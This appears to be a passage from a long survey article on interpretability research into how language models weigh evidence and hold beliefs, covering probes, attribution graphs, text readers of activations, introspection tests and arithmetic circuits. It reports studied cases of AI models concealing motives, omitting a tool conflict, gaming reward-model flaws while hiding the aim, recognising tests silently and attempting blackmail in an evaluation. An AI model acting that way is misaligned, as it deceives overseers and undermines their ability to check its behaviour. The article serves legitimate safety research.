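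Three of the models overcame the problem when they reasoned in text before answering, because they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave both a record and a summary of 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67. Their answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted, which suggests that the weight came from the text itself. Among leading commercial models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and the replies of such models don't show where the weight comes from.

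The results are good evidence that most of these models carry no running count that can easily be moved from one place to another, but weaker support for the claim that they don't represent evidence at all. A transformer cannot reread its prompt, because attention takes information from the activations at earlier tokens. If a model can recover some of the weight from the activations at 64 separate outcomes, the evidence is spread across those activations, and a probe that read all of them might find it. Li and colleagues describe their evidence on where the weight is as behavioural and leave the circuit for later work. They had also fixed predictions for three of the models in advance. The predictions about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form of that dependence held in only three of eight.

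The experiments also cover only evidence in the prompt. The model in the poverty example learned the figure of 15 per cent in training, so the forum posts are not in its context. Each post changed its weights slightly, and frequent repetition might make the belief harder to revise. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to give the same probability, one on examples that resemble observations and the other directly on the number, and then comparing how quickly they change their answers when given contrary evidence. Until someone does such an experiment, it remains unclear whether learned beliefs are harder to revise when there is more evidence behind them.

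### Whether models give scientific evidence the right weight

Real evidence is more varied than coin tosses. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. They showed a model up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and asked for the probability of the hypothesis after each one.

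They measured each update by the change in the log odds, in units called decibans:

update = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Suppose a result moves a model's probability for a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. The odds rise from 1 to 4, an update of 6 decibans. (Igoe and colleagues call this the weight of evidence, an older use of the term for the force of one new item. In the coin experiments, weight meant how strongly an existing belief resists change.) The researchers then compared the size of the model's updates with how much the odds of the hypotheses being true actually rose. A slope of 1 means that these odds rose by 6 decibans after a 6-deciban update. A slope below 1 means that they rose by less, so the model overreacts.

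Every model overreacted. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning. At that slope, the result in the example would have justified a move from 0.5 to only about 0.54. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. The best slope, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 the researchers had trained with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

Another version of Qwen3, trained to output a probability directly, made the most accurate forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41. It also depended more on the order of the results than the other trained versions did. The combined effect of a supporting and a contradicting result should equal the sum of their separate effects, but for this version it differed from that sum by about 4 decibans, compared with less than 1 for the versions that gave their probabilities in words. A probe that checked only whether this model's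 final probabilities were accurate would miss these faults.

The results agree with the coin experiments in one respect. Giving old observations too little weight is the same as reacting too strongly to new ones, and most of the models that Li and colleagues tested did this with records. But the biology test uses only stated probabilities, so it cannot show whether a model misjudges the evidence or judges it correctly and then reports it badly. Every model's stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average after supporting and contradicting results, so the models clearly extract something from the evidence, but the kind of error they make is in the size of the change.

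### Trusting a source

Li and colleagues also tested whether models consider how reliable a source is. They stated a probability of heads and added that the source had been right 95 or 55 per cent of the time in earlier tasks. An ideal observer would discount the less reliable source at once, and would drop either source's claim if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept the stated probability when asked about the next hundred tosses, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

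Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models to study what happens when a tool or a user proposes an answer. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. A model could reject 138 just by checking the last digit, but 137 would pass that check because it also ends in 7.

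They describe the model's final choice between the proposed answer v and another answer y by

final log odds = b × original log odds + effect of the proposal

The original log odds are those the model gave to v over y before it saw the proposal. For an ideal reasoner b is 1, because a proposal adds evidence and leaves the earlier judgement intact. In arithmetic, b was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. If a model at first gives 127 ten times the probability of 137 and b is 0.4, its original preference counts as only 10^0.4, or about 2.5 to 1, before the proposal's own effect is added. Proposing an answer therefore reduced the weight of the models' original preferences, and reduced it more when the proposal came from a tool than when the same proposal came from a user.

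Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they already found it plausible, so a tool that makes the same mistakes as the model does more harm than one that makes random mistakes at the same rate. A single number for how much a model trusts its calculator would not capture this. A model identifies the source of a message from text, so anyone who can write text that looks like a tool's output also gets the extra trust.

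Some models adopted answers that they had reasons to reject. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer to a problem and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with the same answer proposed. In logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected an answer when checking it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when solving the problem. In scientific problems, the rate was as high as 99.4 per cent. Because the trials were separate, these models may not have checked the answer while solving the problem.

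Kawada and Kellis could read from a direction in Llama's activations whether a proposed answer was valid, but steering along that direction barely changed the model's choice. In Google's Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did affect the choice. Llama therefore represented a good reason to reject the answer without using it, and a probe for that reason would have misled researchers about why the model answered as it did. The model's stated verdict was no more reliable, because it could change to fit an answer after the researchers had altered it.

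### Circuits that show what an answer was based on

Finding the basis of an answer requires tracing which representations produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In the Dallas example described earlier, replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento", so the step through Texas was part of the basis for "Austin". But the researchers also found a shortcut that ran alongside this step, so even this simple answer had more than one basis.

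Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a circuit that affects whether it answers questions about a person or thing. Features for declining to answer are active by default. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress these refusal features, and the model answers. It may invent some facts because a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model has not learned the fact requested.

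This circuit gives the model something like a judgement about its own knowledge, but it detects only familiarity. Suppose a user asks where a moderately famous chemist was born. A feature that responds to the chemist's name suggests that the model may have learned the answer, but it isn't evidence for any particular town. If this circuit alone determined whether the model answered, the model would give a guessed birthplace as readily as one that appeared in a hundred biographies in its training data.

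A model can also choose an ending before it writes the words that lead there, which reverses the order of an argument. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed the last word of the second line. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The model had therefore chosen candidates for the last word in advance. Such features appeared in about half the poems examined.

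Planning backwards helps a model write a rhyme, but it is a bad way to reach a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which the model worked backwards from a user's hint about the answer. In an invented example, a user asks for the cost of seven tickets and says she got 84 pounds. The model could look up the price of a ticket and multiply it by seven. Or it could divide 84 by 7 and write that a ticket costs 12 pounds, so seven cost 84. The two replies might be identical, but in the second calculation the price depends on the total, and the user's figure is the only basis for both. An attribution graph could reveal this with an arrow from the hint to the price.

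Lindsey and colleagues claim only to show that such mechanisms exist in particular cases, and they chose cases where their method worked. A graph also shows only what influenced an answer. To judge whether the influence was a good reason, someone has to know that a user's guess is weak evidence for the price of a ticket, and the graph doesn't contain that information.

### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, start from a philosophical account in which a reason can support several propositions to different degrees, making each more probable to the person who has the reason. Reasons can also conflict, so a rational person has to combine them before reaching a belief. Hornischer and Leitgeb treat reasons as vectors that add up like physical forces, and apply this idea to neurons as a first step towards the programme Chalmers proposed.

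They choose a set of inputs and record a neuron's activation on each. This list is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition is the set of inputs for which it is true, such as all the images that show the digit 3. To calculate how strongly the neuron supports the proposition, one multiplies the probability of each input by e raised to the neuron's activation on it, then compares the odds of the proposition before and after:

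strength = ½ × ln(odds after / odds before)

Take four equally likely images and two neurons (the activations are invented):

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| another 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| an 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the update, the odds that the image shows a 3 are 2 to 2. Neuron A multiplies the probability of each 3 by e, so the odds become 2e to 2 and its strength is ½ ln e = 0.5. Neuron B has a strength of −0.5, so it counts against a 3. Together the neurons give every image the same value, so the two reasons cancel and their combined strength is 0.

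In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb found weak reasons in the early layers and strong ones in the later layers. They also tested a small language model on film reviews. Of the 896 numbers in the residual stream at the last layer, they changed the five that most strongly supported "positive" or "negative" and set the five that most opposed that verdict to their average values. This reversed about 98 per cent of the model's correct verdicts. The selected numbers clearly affect the output, although one would expect this in the last layer, just before the model answers.

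Apart from the factor of ½, the strength has the same form as the update that Igoe and colleagues measured, but it is calculated from activations, not from what the model does with them. If neuron A's activations were 2 instead of 1, its strength would double to 1, though it would separate the 3s from the other digits no better. A more serious problem is that the method does not by itself separate evidence for a conclusion from the conclusion. It counts a neuron as a reason for a proposition whenever the neuron tends to be active when the proposition is true. A neuron that detects whether a review is positive would therefore count as a strong reason for "this review is positive", and so would a neuron that only copies the model's finished verdict.

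### What a readable record would have to contain

A developer who asked why the model believes that the poverty rate was 15 per cent would want an answer along these lines (the entries are invented):

| What the record has to contain | Entry for the figure of 15 per cent | How to test the entry |
|---|---|---|
| the evidence and its source | forum posts in the training text | train without the posts and see whether the belief changes |
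| how strongly each item supports the belief | one post makes 15 slightly more probable | add similar items and measure the updates |
| how far the items depend on each other | most posts copy one early post | add copies and independent reports, and compare the updates |
| evidence against the belief | one statistical report gives 12.4 | make the report more prominent and see whether confidence falls |
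| what the model used in this answer | the remembered figure, with no check of its source | suppress the representation and see whether the answer changes |
| the weight of the belief | about three independent observations | show the model contrary reports and see how quickly it changes its answer |

Current methods can supply parts of this record for evidence in the prompt. Attribution graphs can sometimes show what the model used, and researchers can measure the weight of a belief by adding observations. But nobody has yet read that weight directly from the activations, and the coin experiments suggest that there may be no single place to read it from. For evidence in the training text, the tests in the first and third rows would require retraining the model, which is possible for small models but very expensive for large ones.

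The record would also have to show accurately which sources depend on each other. If 5,000 posts all copy one mistaken figure, they amount to about one observation. A model that gave each post full weight would be very hard to correct. Its record could accurately show that the belief has great weight, which would explain why new evidence barely changes it, but the belief would still be unjustified.

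## Whether inner readings show what the model itself holds true

In the poverty example, the model writes that the rate was 4 per cent but uses 15 in its calculations. A probe that reads the model's beliefs should give 15. Such a probe would be most useful in cases like this, where a model's words and its inner state may differ. These cases are also the hardest test, because when a model says what it believes, a probe that only predicts its next statement looks just as good as one that detects belief.

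### Models that give wrong answers

Researchers can separate what a model says from what it knows by training it to make mistakes for one named speaker, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The experimenters knew both the right answer and the wrong one the model had learned to give, so they could check which one a probe's output matched. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the right answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

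The models therefore still represented the right answer, but they may have needed it to produce the wrong one. Suppose a model learns to add 10 to every sum for this speaker. Given 20 + 30, it could compute 50 and then change it to 60, and a probe would find the 50. If a model outputs a false answer without computing the true one, a probe can't find the true answer.

Instructions to lie can change the reading. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on labeling factual statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions. It describes a "flip" in the models' representations specifically under the deceptive instructions. If a model has to lie about "Paris is in France", a probe for belief should still read "true", while a probe for the coming answer should switch to "false". A reading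 that flips with the instruction may therefore come from a probe for the answer, or the instruction may have changed what the model treats as true during the conversation.

The two studies are compatible because the right answer can stay readable along one direction while another direction, closer to the output, reverses. A developer would need to know which direction a probe had found. Training a probe on ordinary facts does not show which one it found, and probes trained this way also failed on sycophantic lies.

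### Teaching a model something false

In those experiments, the models presumably knew the truth and said something else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe falsehoods. This separates belief from truth, because if a model believes a false statement, a probe for belief should read "true" for it.

For each false claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the claim in the model's instructions and editing the weights that store the original fact.

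One of the 24 claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how widely the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test how firmly it held the belief, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

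Claims from the documents affected all these tasks, and the model mostly kept them under pressure, except for some obvious falsehoods. Claims from the instructions also spread to related tasks, but the model often dropped them when challenged. Editing the weights worked badly throughout. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning barely changed beliefs that came from documents. But these beliefs were not always consistent. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

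Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims and the facts they replaced. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Its classifications matched what the model had learned from the documents instead of the facts, which is good evidence for the view that probes can read belief. But it did the same for claims that the model had received only in its instructions and gave up under pressure. The probe could not distinguish belief from supposition, which is the problem Chalmers raised.

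A stricter test looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. These are the results for false claims that came from documents:

| Type of claim | Example | Did the probe identify it as false? |
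|---|---|---|
| event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | no |
| conceivable recent event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | in two of five topics |
| subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | usually |
| obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | usually |

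Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may believe a claim even if a probe can pick it out. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have used traces of this, although the true implanted claims were included to control for such traces. When the probe missed a claim, the model may still not have believed it, because the result showed only that a linear probe at one layer could not separate the claim from true ones.

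### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a reader that describes an activation in ordinary language without being told what to look for. It works like an SAE with text in place of the list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training minimises

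loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to turn descriptions into accurate copies, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better copies. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that the copies capture:

score = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − average activation‖²

If the loss is 0.15 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, the score is 0.7. The finished readers scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

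The method helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first obvious hint, appeared in the user's message. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

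In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers thought Claude had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

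They also looked for signs that Claude suspected a test. They read descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation, and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced a suspicion. Among ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering Claude towards or away from thinking about tests raised or lowered it as expected. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Claude assigned a 20 per cent probability to being in a test. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed.

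The most demanding audit used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this aim. Reward models score a model's answers during training. Haiku had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents equipped with the text reader could identify the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of its descriptions may have come from information about the invented study in its own weights instead of from the activation.

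### Why a good copy can come from a false description

The loss compares one activation with another and does not measure whether the text is accurate. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Rome" whenever an activation represented Paris, and "Paris" whenever it represented Rome. If the reconstructor had learned the same code, it could reproduce the activations perfectly from wrong descriptions. To make such codes less likely, the researchers first trained both parts on readable summaries by another Claude model. They also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the wording probably carried little hidden information. But the code in this example would survive translation, because the names would still be swapped.

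Invented details are the more common problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the reader's description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about input texts, and the rate did not fall during training. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Removing true claims from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

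All these error rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no equivalent way to check a claim that Claude believes it is being tested. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible belief that the activation doesn't contain.

Editing a description provides better evidence. In one experiment, researchers instructed Claude that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude along the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which number to produce, so the description had probably captured something that Claude used to decide. The setting was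 fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced another reader, the Jacobian lens. It gives a ranked list of words, or parts of words, that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

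To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. The effects form a matrix called a Jacobian, which they average over 1,000 prompts. Suppose that raising one number by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.01 in another (the figures are invented). The effects per unit are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. Averaging picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say. If J is the average matrix for a layer and h an activation there, the reading is

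word probabilities = softmax(W × normalise(J h))

where W is the model's own matrix for converting a final activation into word scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

The main evidence comes from experiments that swap one concept for another inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the direction for "spider" did not simply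 contain the number 8.

A word can also appear in the reading without affecting how the model does its task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, from "Spanish" to "French" and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The same reading can therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use in one task and fail it in another.

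To find out what these contents do in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and find answers in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries and analogies, and with the heaviest suppression it could answer almost no questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Mathematics suffered less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results. Anthropic's statement that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is broad, since the losses varied with the task and the strength of the suppression.

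The lens can also show conflict that a model leaves out of its answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer for it, choosing the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for that option, so its text alone would have suggested that it agreed.

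In the blackmail evaluation, the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The drop in stated suspicion is unsurprising, because lens directions affect which words the model says. The rise in blackmail suggests that the suspicion had helped to restrain Claude, although it still refused in most runs.

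Like an SAE's list of features, this list of words doesn't show the model's attitude to a concept. "Fake" appeared both when Claude suspected that search results were fabricated and when it was about to invent a software bug and present it as real. An auditor could tell only from the context whether the word reflected a judgement about someone else's text or Claude's own plan. The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection", a type of attack through text, appears as two separate words.

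### Whether to trust the model's own report

If a model can describe its inner states, developers might not need a separate tool to read them. To test whether it can, researchers inject a concept by steering and ask the model what it notices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite Lindsey's finding that models can sometimes report the injected concept.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the test with the lens directions. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to report anything it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" as the model read the prompt, it named lightning in its report but did not say the word earlier. It named the injected concept in most trials. In a related test, disabling 1 per cent of the attention units in the relevant layers cut the rate of correct reports from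 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random units had no such effect. The reports therefore depended on the injected state and on a particular route through the network.

A report can have a real inner cause and still be wrong. When the researchers did not inject a thought but started the model's answer with a claim to have detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. The model named something it did represent, but nobody had injected it.

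Reports also leave out most of what a model represents. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but injecting it led to reports nearly as often as injecting the lens directions themselves. Injecting the remainder led to few reports, even at several times the strength. A model may therefore be in a state that it doesn't report.

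These tests are also much easier than reporting a belief. The experimenters add one strong concept and ask about it straight away. A model that honestly reports "lightning" may still be unable to report whether it believes a storm is coming, and it might not report that belief if it had a reason to hide it.

### What would show that a reading was right

For most of a model's beliefs, there is no known correct answer to check a reading against, so researchers build models whose inner states they think they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was in neither the training text nor the prompt, so a method could not simply find it there. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used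 only its outputs. The correct answer was known, but the test could not show that looking inside was necessary.

Built models also differ from ordinary ones because training on a narrow set of documents can leave traces, which a reader may detect instead of the belief. Agreement between two readers is stronger evidence if they have different weaknesses. The text reader and the attribution graph agreed about the answer 491, but they share a weakness, since neither could have confirmed a belief that had no effect on the output.

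A better test would use models that say the same thing for different reasons. Researchers could train one on documents from a world in which the poverty rate was 15 per cent. They could train another on documents that give 11.4, and teach it to say 15 whenever anyone asks. A third could learn 11.4 and get an instruction to assume 15:

| Model | Answer when asked | Figure used when nothing rewards 15 | Correct reading of belief |
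|---|---|---|---|
| learned 15 from documents | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| learned 11.4, trained to say 15 | 15 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| learned 11.4, told to assume 15 | 15 | 11.4, once the instruction is gone | 11.4, with 15 as a supposition |

The researchers would first have to check the third column, because training a model to say 15 might also change what it believes. Someone who did not know which model was which would then use the reader to predict the third column from the activations behind the answer "15". A probe for the model's upcoming answer would give 15 for all three models. Slocum and colleagues' probe could also wrongly give 15 for the third model if it again read claims from instructions as true. The test should include many topics and some models whose answers match their beliefs, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as misses.

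If a reader passed, researchers could steer the state it identified and check that the model's calculations changed as predicted. They would also have to keep the reader out of training, since training a model against a reader can teach the model to hide the signal. The test would still depend on the model's behaviour revealing the belief in some setting. If a model concealed a belief in every setting researchers tried, the third column would be wrong, and a correct reading would count as an error.

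## How much of a network present methods explain

A reader that passed such a test would still cover only the beliefs researchers asked about, whereas an exhaustive explanation would cover everything a network computes. Researchers have come closest to an exhaustive explanation with small transformers that do arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It memorised these and only much later began to get the others right, a delay known as grokking.

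The researchers then worked out the network's method from its weights. It is easier to follow with a modulus of 5. The network places each number on a circle, where each step of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, it adds their angles, 216 and 288, which makes 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between 144 degrees and that answer's own angle. It does the same on a second circle, where each step is a turn of 144 degrees, and adds the two scores:

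| Possible answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second circle is needed because neighbouring answers get similar scores on the first. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer on a single circle would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The real network used five circles, each with its own step size, or frequency.

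Several tests supported this account. Cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. A simple formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the output scores cut the loss by 70 per cent. The account also explained the sudden improvement during training. The circuit had formed gradually over about 8,000 passes through the data, and accuracy jumped when the network lost its memorised answers.

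### What the first explanation left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but 79 neurons had no well-fitting formula. They also described the neurons' inputs and outputs without explaining how the neurons turned one into the other.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that some networks use a method other than adding angles. It calls adding angles the clock and the other method the pizza, because the second works inside the circle. The network averages the points for the two numbers. For 3 and 4, the average is at 252 degrees, halfway between them, and 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 252 gives 504 degrees, the same total as before. The clock has to multiply numbers, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. But the pizza's signal is weak when the two points are nearly opposite each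 other. For 0 and 2, the average is only 0.31 of the way to the edge.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate the whole area, which is proportional to the score the network needs. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps most where the main signal is weak. The researchers trained 151 networks to check the explanation, which requires each neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output. In 100 of the networks, every neuron they counted met this requirement. The other 51 each had at least one exception.

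*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a single description of how networks with one to four layers do modular addition. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

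In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper from the same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that the 2023 study had released as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both kinds, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If they are right, the standard account of how these networks add the angles was wrong, although Nanda and colleagues had described the circles and final scores correctly.

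Better descriptions can also make a network look simpler. A network trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a clear pattern by renumbering the inputs as exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents start again at 0 after 3, so 5 counts as 1, and the answer is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The network had turned multiplication into addition, and researchers had missed this because they used the original numbering. Some of what looks like noise in larger networks could have a similar cause.

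### Replacing what should not matter

A formula can fit a neuron closely and still leave out something the network uses. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test. Any explanation implies that some differences between inputs do not matter at a given point in the network. The experimenter replaces the activation at that point with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then checks whether the network performs as well as before.

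Suppose someone explains a pizza network, again with a modulus of 5 and two circles, by claiming that each circle's signal depends only on the sum. Since 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both give 2, exchanging their signals on the first circle only should then make no difference. But on that circle the signal has a strength of 0.81 for 3 + 4 and only 0.31 for 0 + 2. After the exchange, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one for 3 + 4 falls from 1.12 to 0.77, so the loss on that sum rises. The loss on 0 + 2 falls by less, so the average loss rises. The test shows that the explanation leaves out the distance between the two numbers.

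Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a network that checks whether brackets balance and to induction in a small language model. Induction means continuing a repeated phrase. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Harry", an attention unit raises the probability of "Potter". Many researchers regard induction as one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from around the time of GPT-4's release, one participant guesses that simple code for strict induction would recover only 10 to 20 per cent of what these attention units contribute. Another says this agrees with their causal scrubbing results. The units probably do much else besides induction.

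Causal scrubbing measures average performance over a sample of inputs, so an explanation can pass it and still fail on rare inputs that the sample missed. This matters for the claim that a model will never lie, because a lie on even one rare input would make the claim false.

### Turning explanations into proofs

A proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks had one attention unit and no neurons, and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The explanation of how they work is short. The network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next number down, and copies what it attends to.

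A computer can prove the network's accuracy exactly by running it on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, but this requires no understanding of the network. If the explanation is correct, a computer should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less work. For example, the explanation implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the network's parts can be analysed separately. A proof based on this needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and allow for the worst possible order.

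| Basis of the proof | Calculations required | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| the network's division into parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

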